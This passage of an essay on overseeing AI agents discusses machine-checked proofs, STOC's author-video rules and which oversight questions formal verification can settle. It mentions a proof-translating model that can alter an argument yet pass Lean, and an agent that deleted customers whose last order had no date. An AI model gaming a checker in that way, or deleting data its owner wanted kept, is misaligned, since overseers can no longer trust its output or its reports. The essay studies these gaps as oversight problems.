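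The written proof can also differ from the one the computer checks. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, argue that OpenAI's Lean proof doesn't correspond to its written proof of the same result. A model that translates a proof into Lean succeeds once Lean accepts the output, so it can change the argument and still succeed. They also prove that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than predicting whether a program will ever finish.

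This doesn't affect the theorem, because a valid proof establishes the formal statement regardless of any text written beside it. But it does matter to someone reading the paper to learn why the theorem is true. Like the shop's employee reading step 5 of the refund, that reader has a plausible explanation that may not be the reasoning that produced the result.

### Verified and understood

The mathematician Benjamin Friedman believes theorems that Lean has checked, but calls this basically an appeal to authority (*Human skepticism and formal verification*, Proofs and Prompts, 2026). Friedman thinks mathematicians know that a result is true only once they have studied it and convinced themselves. By this strict standard, most people know very little mathematics, but it does separate having a correct proof from understanding it. Until recently, someone who had a correct proof of a hard theorem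 nearly always understood it, because there was no other way to get one.

According to *Explaining the New Policies* from STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, AI tools have made it much easier for people to write papers that solve important open problems without understanding the problem or why anyone studies it. The committee worried about talks by speakers who couldn't answer basic questions about their own results.

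Authors may each submit at most five papers to STOC 2027, under their own names, and the organisers publish every submission. Each paper also needs a 20- to 30-minute video in which an author explains the main ideas, the difficulties and why the result matters. Authors may use AI to prepare the slides, but STOC's *Author Video Instructions* require a human presenter, and the explanation should reflect the authors' own understanding. Reviewers don't have to watch the video, but they may reject a paper for a poor talk without considering its technical merits.

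So the conference can reject a correct proof of an important theorem because nobody on the author list can explain it. This rule makes more sense for a meeting where people come to learn ideas they can use elsewhere than for one that only collects true statements. But a video may not measure understanding, since an author could rehearse an explanation that a model wrote, and viewers can't question a recording.

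The rule is at least feasible. STOC lists 1,665 submissions, about twice as many as in each of the previous two years. Watching every video once would take 555 to 833 hours, or six to eight hours for each of the committee's 99 members. Reading and checking the proofs would take far longer.

### Which oversight tasks resemble proofs

A task resembles a proof if somebody can state exactly what has to be true, if valid steps guarantee a valid whole, and if the text the machine checks contains everything relevant. Only a few of the questions people ask about agents meet all three conditions.

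| Question for an overseer | Suitable method | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Can the payment program pay twice for one recorded fault? | Machine-checked proof | The rule is exact, and it concerns only the program and its ledger |
| Do most trials find that iron tablets reduce tiredness? | Sampling or debate | No single trial decides the answer |
| Has the shop already compensated this customer? | A search of other records | The fact may be missing from everything the agent saw |
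| Did a run of 5,000 necessary steps do what its owner wanted? | None that is dependable | One error can be fatal, and nobody has stated the aim exactly |

Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using Lean for the mathematical parts of an argument and debate for the parts that rest on uncertain evidence. This combination would help most with the second kind of question, where an argument may mix statistics with judgements about which studies to trust. It does not address the last kind, which includes much of the work people now give to agents.

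Some of that work could be made easier to check. Instead of reading 5,000 steps of a database move, the shop could ask the agent to write a program for the job, with a machine-checked proof that the program keeps every customer who has ordered in the past ten years. An employee would have to read only the statement being proved, which could be two lines long even if the proof were long and strange.

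But the agent in the earlier example deleted customers whose last order had no date, and the statement doesn't mention those customers. A program that deleted all of them would satisfy the statement, and every kernel would accept the proof. Whoever writes the statement has to remember the missing dates, just as someone had to remember zero in Fermat's theorem. Here, though, no failed proof would reveal the omission.
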